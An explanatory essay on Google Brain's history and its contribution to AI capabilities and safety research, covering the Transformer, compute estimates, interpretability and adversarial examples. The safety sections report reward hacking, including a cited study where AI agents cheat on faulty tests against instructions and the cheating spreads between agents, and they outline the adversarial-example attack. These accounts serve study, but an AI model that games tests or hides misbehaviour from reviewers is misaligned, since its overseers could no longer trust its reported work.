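# Google Brain's legacy for AI capabilities and AI safety

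## What Google Brain was and how its effect can be judged

Google Brain was Google's research team for deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains large neural networks on data. It began in 2011 and ended in April 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind, the other large AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Brain's researchers helped create the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and built TensorFlow, a widely used software library for training networks. Some of them wrote early papers on making AI systems safe, and some left to found or join rival laboratories. The team advanced both AI capabilities and safety research, and it is not obvious which it advanced more.

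### Neural networks, training and compute

A neural network is a long calculation made up of many small, similar steps. Its units are called neurons, after the nerve cells that loosely inspired them. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer of neurons. For a picture, the network's input is the brightness of the pixels, and its output might be a score for "motorcycle".

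The weights determine what the network does. They usually start random, and training adjusts them. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output was, works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. After millions of repetitions, the network can sort pictures that were not in its training data, although no programmer wrote a rule for what a motorcycle looks like.

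The usual way of measuring the error requires people to supply the right answer for every example. The Google engineer Jeff Dean and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng, who founded Brain with the neuroscientist Greg Corrado, described this drawback in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (2012). To build a system that tells cars from motorcycles, a team first has to collect tens of thousands of correctly labelled pictures. Labelling takes a lot of work, while the web is full of unlabelled pictures. Much of Brain's early research was about how to use them.

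Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a network. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Training takes several FLOPs per weight for each example, so doubling both the number of weights and the number of examples roughly quadruples the compute.

Dean had run into this limit long before Brain existed. As a student in 1990, he trained networks on a machine with 32 processors and expected impressive results. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said neural networks had needed about a million times more compute to work on real problems. Dean (2022) recalled that they did well on toy problems, failed on practical ones and fell out of favour in the 1990s. By his account, computers became fast enough between 2008 and 2010.

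All of this concerns capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. AI safety is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. For example, being able to write software that breaks into a company's network is a capability. Whether a model breaks in when its user only asked for a list of weak passwords is a question of safety. The same research can affect both, which is partly why Brain's record is hard to assess as a whole.

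### From a side project to a merger

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Google Brain*, Dean ran into Ng in a Google "microkitchen" in early 2011 and heard about Project Marvin, an internal experiment with neural networks. Dean began working on it in his "20 percent time", the part of the week that Google let employees spend on projects they chose. He brought in Corrado, and Ng invited one of his graduate students, Quoc Le. The project began at X, Google's laboratory for experimental ventures. X's *Brain* dates the project's move into Google proper to late 2012.

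The team became part of Google Research, with Dean at its head, and worked somewhat like a university department, taking in students and teaching. It also contributed to products. The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) credited it with making speech recognition on Android phones almost as good as human transcription. The Benton Institute's *The Great AI Awakening* includes a passage from that article that mentions interns, residents and "ninja" classes for people from other departments.

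Brain allocated its computing power in the same spirit. In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, the host told Dean about the view of a former OpenAI vice-president who had later worked at Google that OpenAI was willing to stake everything on one project, whereas Google gave every researcher a quota of compute. Dean said he would "somewhat agree". Quotas help researchers try many different ideas but make it harder to train one enormous model.

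The split between laboratories made this worse. Brain had large language models, other groups in Brain and Google Research were building models that handled images as well as text, and DeepMind was working separately on both kinds. Dean told Latent Space that he wrote a one-page memo calling this fragmentation stupid because it divided the company's compute and best people. He proposed a single joint model, which became Gemini.

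Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described it as the company's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Pichai and Hassabis, the chief executives of Google and DeepMind, similarly promised in *Google DeepMind* that the combined team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, a note to his staff, Hassabis (2023) wrote that building more capable AI "safely and responsibly" called for greater speed. Hassabis, who had launched DeepMind in 2010, took charge of the new unit. Dean became Google's chief scientist, a post he gave up in August 2026 to start a company (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). The rest of Google Research carried on separately.

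### The cat experiment

Brain first became famous for a network that learned to detect cats. The experiment shows what the team brought to the field, but people have often described it wrongly.

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained an autoencoder on 10 million unlabeled images of 200 by 200 pixels, each a frame from a different YouTube video. An autoencoder is a network that has to reproduce its input from an internal description. The training objective did not specify cats, faces or any other object. It penalized differences between the original image and the reconstruction. It also penalized internal activity, to push the network to describe each image with only a few active groups of neurons.

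The network had a billion weights, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million, and no single machine could train it. So the team divided each copy of the network across 169 machines and ran five copies at once, each on its own fifth of the images. Each copy sent its adjustments to central servers and fetched updated weights without waiting for the others, so one slow machine could not hold up all the rest. The whole system ran for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Dean's 1990 thesis had compared the same two ways of dividing the work, by parts of the network and by batches of examples.

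After training, the researchers looked for neurons that had learned to respond to particular things. Unlike training, this step required labelled pictures. They measured how well each neuron, on its own, separated cat faces from everything else in a test set. The best neuron was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no cat" and less than 68% for simple image filters. For human faces, the best neuron reached 81.7%. When the team removed the images with detectable faces from the training data and trained the network again, that figure fell to 72.5%, no better than a simple filter, so the network had learned its face detector from the data.

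These are modest numbers for a detector, and the result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mattered more to other researchers. Le and colleagues added a final layer, trained the network further on labelled images and got 15.8% of pictures right across 22,000 categories, where the best earlier result was 9.3%. The paper's control run suggests that about two thirds of this gain came from training a very large network on ordinary labelled pictures, since the same network reached 13.6% without any training on unlabelled data. Dean and Ng instead attributed the 70% relative improvement to the vast supply of unlabelled data. The data were split slightly differently in earlier work, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is wide.

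Dean drew the lesson about size anyway. He told Patel that the result convinced him to keep scaling up neural networks.

### Whose work counts as Brain's

When Google announced the merger, it credited Brain and DeepMind jointly with a single list of achievements. The list included AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's systems for playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, as well as TensorFlow, which came from Brain. Such a list is useless for working out what Brain did, though it is reasonable in a message meant to bring two teams together. Brain's work can also be confused with that of Google Research, because Brain belonged to it for most of its life, but plenty of Google Research's work came from other groups.

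The affiliations printed on papers are the safest guide to how much of the work was Brain's. Six of the cat paper's eight authors gave Google addresses, but Le, who led the experiments, and Ng gave Stanford ones, so Stanford deserves a share of the credit. People's affiliations need the same check. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, came from DeepMind, so counting him among Brain's alumni overstates Brain's influence.

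Later accounts need checking even when they come from insiders. X writes that the team fed the network thumbnails of cats, which would make its discovery of cats less interesting, but according to the paper the frames were chosen at random. In 2025 Dean remembered 2,000 computers and a 60% improvement, while the paper gives 1,000 and 70%. A New York Times article, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (2012), reported that accuracy roughly doubled. These errors are minor, but they all concern one well-documented experiment, and claims about who influenced whom are much harder to check than the number of computers.

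Work people did after leaving Brain is harder to attribute to it. If a researcher spent three years at Brain and then founded a company, Brain gets credit or blame only to the extent that those years changed what the researcher did next, and some researchers would have founded their companies anyway.

### The world without Brain

Even when a discovery is correctly attributed to Brain, how much difference Brain made remains an open question. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Dates, authors and test scores are matters of record, but nobody can observe a world without Brain, so any estimate of that effect rests partly on judgement.

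The people who joined Brain would still have been around without it. Ng and Le already worked on deep learning at Stanford, and DeepMind was a year old when Brain started. Google added money, thousands of machines and engineers who knew how to make those machines work together. This suggests that without Brain, the ideas behind the cat experiment would have been around at about the same time, but a demonstration at that scale would have come later. The paper on the experiment traces its main ingredients to earlier research, and *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* noted that some of the ideas were not new and that Google's researchers were "not alone" in using them. Nobody knows how much later the demonstration would have come, but few groups in 2011 could have borrowed 16,000 processor cores for three days.

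Patel asked Dean and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, whether big ideas in the field were inevitable. Shazeer said it did feel as though they were in the air, and pointed to earlier work on related mechanisms, but added that "you need some group to go do it". Dean thought many ideas were partially in the air, meaning that several pieces already exist and someone has to supply the missing one. Shazeer's answer deserves some weight because inventors have more reason to exaggerate their importance than to play it down. However, he was speaking in hindsight, when most successful ideas look inevitable.

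A hypothetical example shows why the delay matters. Suppose a laboratory publishes a better way of training networks in 2015, and a rival would otherwise have published the same method in 2017. Everyone would be using the method by 2025 in either case, so the laboratory brought the systems of 2025 forward by perhaps two years but did not cause them. If a dangerous kind of system takes thirteen more years of work, it arrives in 2028 instead of 2030. Safety researchers who need the new networks for their studies get thirteen years either way, but governments trying to write rules, and safety researchers whose work never depended on the method, have two years less before it arrives.

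The two-year estimate could be too high, because a discovery only speeds up progress if everything else it needs is ready. Dean, for example, was training networks in parallel in 1990, but the hardware the approach needed took almost two decades to arrive. The estimate could also be too low, because an early success attracts money and talent, which bring other discoveries forward.

Whether Brain made AI safer or more dangerous depends on how much it sped up safety research relative to dangerous capabilities. If it advanced safety research by one year and dangerous capabilities by three, safety lost ground, however good Brain's safety papers were. Anyone who argues that the Transformer would have arrived soon without Brain should also ask how soon someone else would have written the safety papers.

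## How much the Transformer and Brain's tools sped up AI

The Transformer probably sped up AI more than anything else Brain worked on, and several groups have tried to measure how much compute it saved. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* as a network for translating text.

The leading language networks before the Transformer were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates at every word. By the end of a long passage, the summary has been updated hundreds of times and has lost much of what it held from the start.

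### How attention works

The Transformer instead relates all the words to one another directly, using a calculation called self-attention. Each word enters as a list of numbers, or vector. The network multiplies this vector by three sets of learned weights to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much each word contributes to each other word, and the values are what they contribute. The whole calculation is

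Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V are tables with one row per word, holding the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each query.

In the phrase "river bank flooded", "bank" could have several meanings, and the other two words show which one is intended. This example follows the real steps with invented numbers, where d is 4 and the query for "bank" is (2, 1, 0, 1).

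| Word | Key | Key times query | Divided by √4 | Share after softmax | First entry of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 10 |
| bank | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| flooded | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 6 |

To multiply a key by the query, the network multiplies their matching entries and adds the products, so "river" scores 2×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 4. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. The new vector for "bank" is the sum of the three values, each multiplied by its share. Its first entry is 0.67×10 + 0.09×1 + 0.24×6, or about 8.2. If that entry tracked whether a word relates to water, the new vector would show that "bank" means the side of a river.

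Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, the number of entries in each vector. If the entries are random with a variance of 1, the dot product of a query and a key has a variance of d, so its typical size is √d. Very large scores would make softmax give almost all the attention to one word. Small changes to the weights would then barely affect the output, and training would stall.

The 2017 network ran eight of these calculations side by side in each layer, so that each could track a different relationship between words, such as the link between a verb and its object. The formula ignores word order, so the team added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position. A small conventional network then processed each word separately. Six such layers read the source sentence and six more wrote the translation. In the layers that wrote the translation,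 a mask gave later words a share of zero so that the network couldn't copy the word it was supposed to predict.

### Why the design suits modern chips

Most researchers train networks on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that can do thousands of multiplications at once as long as none depends on the result of another. An LSTM cannot process the 500th word until it has finished the 499th, so most of the chip sits idle.

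A Transformer computes the scores for every pair of words in a single operation, the product QKᵀ. During training the correct text is already available, so the network can be trained to predict all of its words at once, though it still has to generate new text one word at a time. Any two words are also one step apart in the network, however far apart they are in the text, which makes connections between them easier to learn.

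Attention's drawback is that the number of word pairs it compares grows with the square of the text's length. For n words and vectors of d entries, attention takes on the order of n²d operations, and an LSTM layer takes nd². For a 50-word sentence and the 2017 model's 512-entry vectors, attention needs about 1.3 million operations, compared with 13 million for the LSTM layer. Beyond 512 words, attention needs more arithmetic than the LSTM layer, but the chip can still do it in parallel.

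### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on two standard translation tasks and scored it with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches human translations. The larger of their two models scored 28.4 from English into German. The previous best, 26.36, came from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. From English into French, the larger model scored 41.8, against 40.56 for the best earlier single network and 41.29 for the best earlier ensemble.

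Training the larger Transformer took three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs and used about 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOPs. The smaller one took twelve hours. A well-funded university group could afford this, unlike the cat experiment.

How much less compute the Transformer needed than older methods depends on the comparison. The smaller Transformer beat the best ensemble at translating into German with about a twenty-third of the compute, and the best single network with about a sixth. The same model scored 38.1 on translation into French, below every rival in the paper. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used the same results to estimate that the Transformer reduced compute by a factor of 20 to 50. They took one of their French figures from the German column by mistake, and the top of their range compares a single Transformer with an ensemble, which uses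 more compute by design. Where a Transformer translated better than the earlier single networks, it also used roughly three to seven times less compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually express such savings as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the older method would need to match the newer one. If an LSTM needs 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach a given performance and a Transformer needs 10¹⁹, the gain is 10. For language models, researchers usually measure performance by the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next word.

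Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the gain statistically in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected published results for 231 language models and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights, the amount of training data and the year. They then added a term for Transformers and estimated that the design lowered the loss by about 4.6%, equivalent to a 7.2× gain in compute (95% confidence interval 3.3× to 45.7×). They put the gain from all algorithmic progress over nine years at about 22,000×. Because gains multiply, the Transformer's share is measured on a logarithmic scale. It is about 20%, or nearly two years of progress at the average pace. In the NeurIPS version, they revised the Transformer's gain to 9.6× and its share to 23%.

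Other papers credit the same study with a figure of 60×, but its own estimate is lower. The 60× figure probably comes from a passage where Ho and colleagues quote earlier work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the Transformer matched a 2014 network at English–French translation with 61 times less compute. That comparison covers one translation task and includes everything else that improved between 2014 and 2017.

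Even the lower figure is uncertain. Epoch AI led the study, and its summary, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, warns that the method cannot reliably estimate the impact of specific innovations. The formula also assumes that extra compute helps Transformers and older networks at the same rate.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training both kinds of network at a range of sizes. They found that the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage depends on scale. At a fairly high loss, 3.4 after subtracting the part that no model can remove, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At 2.5 it was 29 times as efficient. Extended to the compute of leading models in 2017, the trend gives about 77×. (The Transformer in these comparisons included some later refinements, but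 they account for little of the gap.)

The gap is wider still at 2023 budgets. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a total gain of 3,360× since the LSTM and attributed 352× of it, or 72% on a logarithmic scale, to the move to early Transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data (3.7×) and several smaller improvements combined (2.6×). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a commentary that relies heavily on this study, likewise puts all later changes to the core learning method at perhaps 10×.

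The estimates of a fifth and nearly three quarters differ partly because the Transformer's advantage grows with budgets, which rise every year, so the growing advantage looks like steady progress. Ho and colleagues' formula attributes much of this gain to the passing of time, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute it to the Transformer.

The trend with scale is more convincing than the exact multiples. None of the networks in the experiments had more than 29 million weights, and the 2023 figure describes training runs tens of thousands of times larger than the largest in the experiments. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the slope. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total changed from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×, and one method of calculation gave a far wider range.

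The comparison also used a single LSTM design with one layer. It did better than a two-layer version, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs, so a better way to scale up LSTMs may exist. The translation systems of 2017 also already combined LSTMs with a form of attention, which the test network lacked. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which put the Transformer at a disadvantage because it tends to do better on long passages.

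These figures measure efficiency, but most progress came from spending more. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in language models to larger models and more data, and only 5–40% to better algorithms. They add that the Transformer may deserve some credit for the increased spending, because it gave companies a reason to invest.

### From compute to years

The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Three years of that growth multiplies compute by about 69 (4.1³), so a 77× gain is equivalent to slightly more than three years of growth. On these assumptions, if the field had stuck with LSTMs, a laboratory would have had to wait until about 2020 for the results that a Transformer could deliver in 2017. A 7.2× gain would be equivalent to about 17 months of growth, and a 352× gain to more than four years.

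These figures are the delay if nobody else had found the Transformer or something as good. If a rival had found one in 2018, the delay would have been about a year. But budgets grew partly because Transformers kept improving as companies spent more. If scaling up LSTMs had produced disappointing results, spending might have slowed, and catching up would have taken longer than calculated.

### Would someone else have found it?

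Researchers disagree about how soon a substitute would have appeared. In a 2021 debate, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued that AI advances mostly through growing budgets and many modest improvements, and that large jumps become rarer as more people enter a field. On this view, when many people work on a problem, someone else is usually close to the same solution. Christiano accepted that the Transformer's gains in translation were evidence against this view, but regarded them as one case among many.

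The writer Gwern Branwen thought nothing comparable to the Transformer was coming. LSTMs seemed to gain little beyond about 100 million weights. Without the Transformer, Branwen argued, some lab would have spent millions of dollars on a giant LSTM and been disappointed, and the field would have plateaued. As evidence, he pointed out that no one had developed an improved LSTM that kept pace with Transformers.

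Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support Branwen's claim about scaling, though they were small. The lack of a rival to the Transformer by 2021 is weaker evidence, because once the Transformer was public, few people had a reason to look for an alternative, and we can't infer much about what they would have found if they had needed one. Alternatives appeared later, such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023. It carries a running summary as an LSTM does but can be trained in parallel, and it competed with Transformers at moderate sizes. However, Gu and Dao had the advantage of knowing what a good language model could do.

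By 2017 most of the Transformer's parts already existed. A group at the University of Montreal had added attention to a translation network in 2014. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, cites earlier uses of self-attention in reading comprehension and summarization. It also cites DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S, two earlier translation networks that did not read text word by word. So at least two strong groups outside Brain were working on the same bottleneck. The decisive experiment also took little compute.

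It still took about three years for anyone to put the parts together. According to the survey *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers in the meantime mostly modified existing attention mechanisms or applied them to new tasks. This gives Branwen some support, but the statistics are inconclusive. Ho and colleagues found a marked speed-up in algorithmic progress when they split their data at the start of 2017, but hardly any when they split it at other years, and they did not consider this strong evidence of a break.

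Only four of the paper's eight authors did the work at Brain. The other four did it elsewhere in Google Research. According to the paper, Jakob Uszkoreit of Google Research proposed replacing the older design with self-attention. Noam Shazeer, at Brain, contributed the scaled scores and the parallel sets of attention, and Ashish Vaswani, also at Brain, built the first models with Illia Polosukhin of Google Research. Without Brain, Google might still have had the idea but taken longer to make it work.

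A delay of one to two years seems the most reasonable guess. It could be a few months if Facebook or DeepMind was closer than it looked, and three years or more if Branwen was right.

### TensorFlow, JAX and the TPU

The speedup from Brain's tools is harder to measure than the Transformer's, and nobody has estimated a compute-equivalent gain for them. The cat experiment ran on DistBelief, software that Google kept internal. Its successor, TensorFlow, automatically calculates how to adjust every weight in a network and runs the same program on different kinds of chips. Google released it to the public in November 2015.

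The Transformer's inventors built a library called tensor2tensor on top of TensorFlow and credited it with "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research". But TensorFlow had predecessors, including Theano from Montreal and Caffe from Berkeley. Facebook released PyTorch in early 2017, little more than a year after TensorFlow, and many researchers found it easier to use. OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard in 2020, and in 2026 it is the usual choice for research, while TensorFlow is used mostly in older products. Since researchers could switch so readily, not having TensorFlow would probably have delayed progress by months rather than years. There would still have been some delay, because PyTorch's developers had TensorFlow to learn from and compete with.

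JAX, which Brain researchers released in 2018, has fewer users, but they include Google, which trains its Gemini models with it. JAX is particularly well suited to Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that mainly do the matrix multiplications neural networks need.

Google developed the TPU after calculating in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognizing the speech, the company would have to double its data centres. Brain's networks created that demand, and its researchers helped work out what the chip should do, but Google's hardware engineers designed it. Google began using the first TPUs in 2015. These could only run networks that had already been trained. Versions for training followed in 2017.

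The Transformer did not depend on TPUs, since its inventors used Nvidia GPUs. TPUs matter more today, when compute is scarce. In October 2025 Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals in AI, announced that it would use up to a million of them, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. TPUs would also have been harder to replace than TensorFlow, because a new chip takes years and a lot of money to develop. However, Google had its own reasons to want cheaper computation, and it is unclear how much credit Brain deserves for the TPU.

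## Brain's safety research and the laboratories its researchers founded

Brain's most influential safety paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), appeared in June 2016, a year before the Transformer. It set out five research problems about accidents, in which a system does harm that its designers did not intend. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Brain. The others came from Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, but OpenAI described the paper as led by Brain researchers (*Concrete AI safety problems*, 2016).

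### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The paper is mostly about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score, or reward. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office.

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
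- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep a stray phone, and nobody has time to check every decision.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a badly chosen objective. Oversight is a problem when designers know what they want but can't practically check for it often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective is right.

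The obvious fixes tend to fail. Designers could subtract reward for a broken vase, but they can't list everything a robot might break. If they penalize every change to the room, the robot will also try to stop people from changing it. They could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Reward hacking is as hard to prevent, because a good measure of success can stop being one when a system optimizes it. A robot that uses more bleach has usually cleaned more, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

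OpenAI acknowledged that many of these problems were not new. The paper's contribution was to put them in a form that machine learning researchers, many of whom were wary of the subject, could work on. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei for the Future of Life Institute, recalled how often speakers at that summer's White House symposia insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Amodei and colleagues avoided scenarios about superintelligence and proposed experiments that people could run immediately. Olah (2016), announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

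DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small computer games. Two standard learning algorithms earned the visible reward but failed the tests of what the designers wanted. For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues had suggested teaching a system to play Atari games from very few reward signals. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and his co-author Paul Christiano, tried a similar approach in which people compared pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour. The system learned from feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, came out of safety research, but it later helped turn language models into ChatGPT and made AI much easier to sell.

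A similar research agenda would probably have appeared within a year or two without Brain. The oversight section of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" draws heavily on an essay that a co-author had already published, and DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had just released another safety paper. Brain's name may have mattered more than the paper's ideas, since it made AI safety respectable to people who had dismissed the field.

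*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) left out privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, though its authors supported work on them. It also included little about systems that deliberately deceive their supervisors, beyond a warning that a capable agent might recognize a trap meant to catch reward hacking. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still presents the five problems, but notes that a later survey widened the field to include monitoring and systemic effects.

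Ten years on, reward hacking is still a problem. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, but agents could submit correct code that failed it or report the fault. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when a shared record showed them a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

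Catching cheats did not always stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record then cheated too. Vaid used only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Still, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without having seen another agent do so, after being told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The 2016 paper had treated reward hacking as something a single system does, and it is harder to contain when it spreads between agents.

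### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In 2013, a team including Ilya Sutskever, who was then at Brain, drew attention to the problem. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation and a quick way to produce such inputs. The paper lists only Google as the affiliation, but Ian Goodfellow was at Brain.

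In their most famous example, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They then changed each colour value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

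The attack runs training in reverse. Instead of adjusting the weights to reduce the error, it leaves them alone and works out which way to move each input value to increase the error:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

Here η is the change to the image, J is the error, ∇ₓJ is how the error changes with each input value, and ε is the step size.

Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. The network in the panda example takes in 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose a neuron gives each number a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 0.007 in the harmful direction shifts the neuron's total by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.03.

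Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to defend the network by training it on adversarial examples with the correct labels. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they had tested the defence only against their own quick attack, and the problem turned out to be much harder. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) showed that altered images could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed.

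Nicholas Carlini, who worked at Brain and later joined Anthropic, became known for breaking other people's defences. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said that researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years but made "very limited progress". He illustrated this with a defence from a leading security conference. The defended model got 92% of ordinary images right, but changing one character in the attack code cut its accuracy under attack to 5%. The best defences improved until about 2020, then levelled off.

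Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, argue in *Position* (2025) that language models have made the problem worse. A misclassified panda is plainly an error, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and an attacker can type anything. Brain's work on adversarial examples therefore did much more to expose a weakness than to fix it. Knowing about the weakness still helps people decide how far to trust a model, but Brain doesn't deserve all the credit for exposing it, because people had studied how to get spam past filters by 2004 and a European group published its own attack on image classifiers in 2013.

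### Looking inside the network

Feature visualization uses nearly the same calculation to find out what a neuron responds to. The researcher starts with an image of random noise, calculates how to change each pixel to activate the neuron more strongly, adjusts the image slightly, and repeats this hundreds of times. If a dog's face emerges, the neuron probably detects dogs' faces. A Montreal group had described the idea in 2009, and the cat experiment had used a version of it to produce its blurry picture of a cat.

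Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce static that activates the neuron but means nothing to a person. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert explained how to prevent this by penalizing sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or by shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes remain. They published the article in Distill, an online journal for interactive explanations that Olah and his Brain colleague Shan Carter had helped launch that year. Before it stopped publishing in 2021, Distill gave interpretability research a recognizable style and a place to publish.

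Many neurons were hard to interpret because they seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a Google image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent the first network's activity using many more units, with only a few active at a time.

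In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this detour had been largely unnecessary. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked with Olah on the original evidence for superposition and now thinks they misread it. Counting positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one language model have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Many apparent mixtures come from a concept broadening during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

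Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on what counts as one job. But others have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's workings can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. In work for an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, was active for both the author of a Gospel and the password cracker John the Ripper, but it contributed the name "John" each time.

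Even if people can understand each neuron, there may be too many to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active, for each word or piece of a word, to predict text almost as well as it normally does. In one family of models, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest to 286,000 in the largest.

Safety work may not need a full account of the network, however. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in altered models, though they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from fully decomposing networks towards catching misbehaviour that models don't reveal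 in their written reasoning.

### Where the researchers went

Amodei joined Brain from the Chinese company Baidu in late 2015 and moved to OpenAI in mid-2016, around the time "Concrete Problems" came out. Olah stayed at Brain until 2018 and then joined OpenAI too. In 2021 they founded Anthropic with several colleagues who had left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders.

Sutskever came to Brain in 2013, when Google bought a small company he had started with Geoffrey Hinton and another of Hinton's students. He left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI, where he pushed for larger models and, from 2023, co-led a team studying how to control superintelligent AI. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

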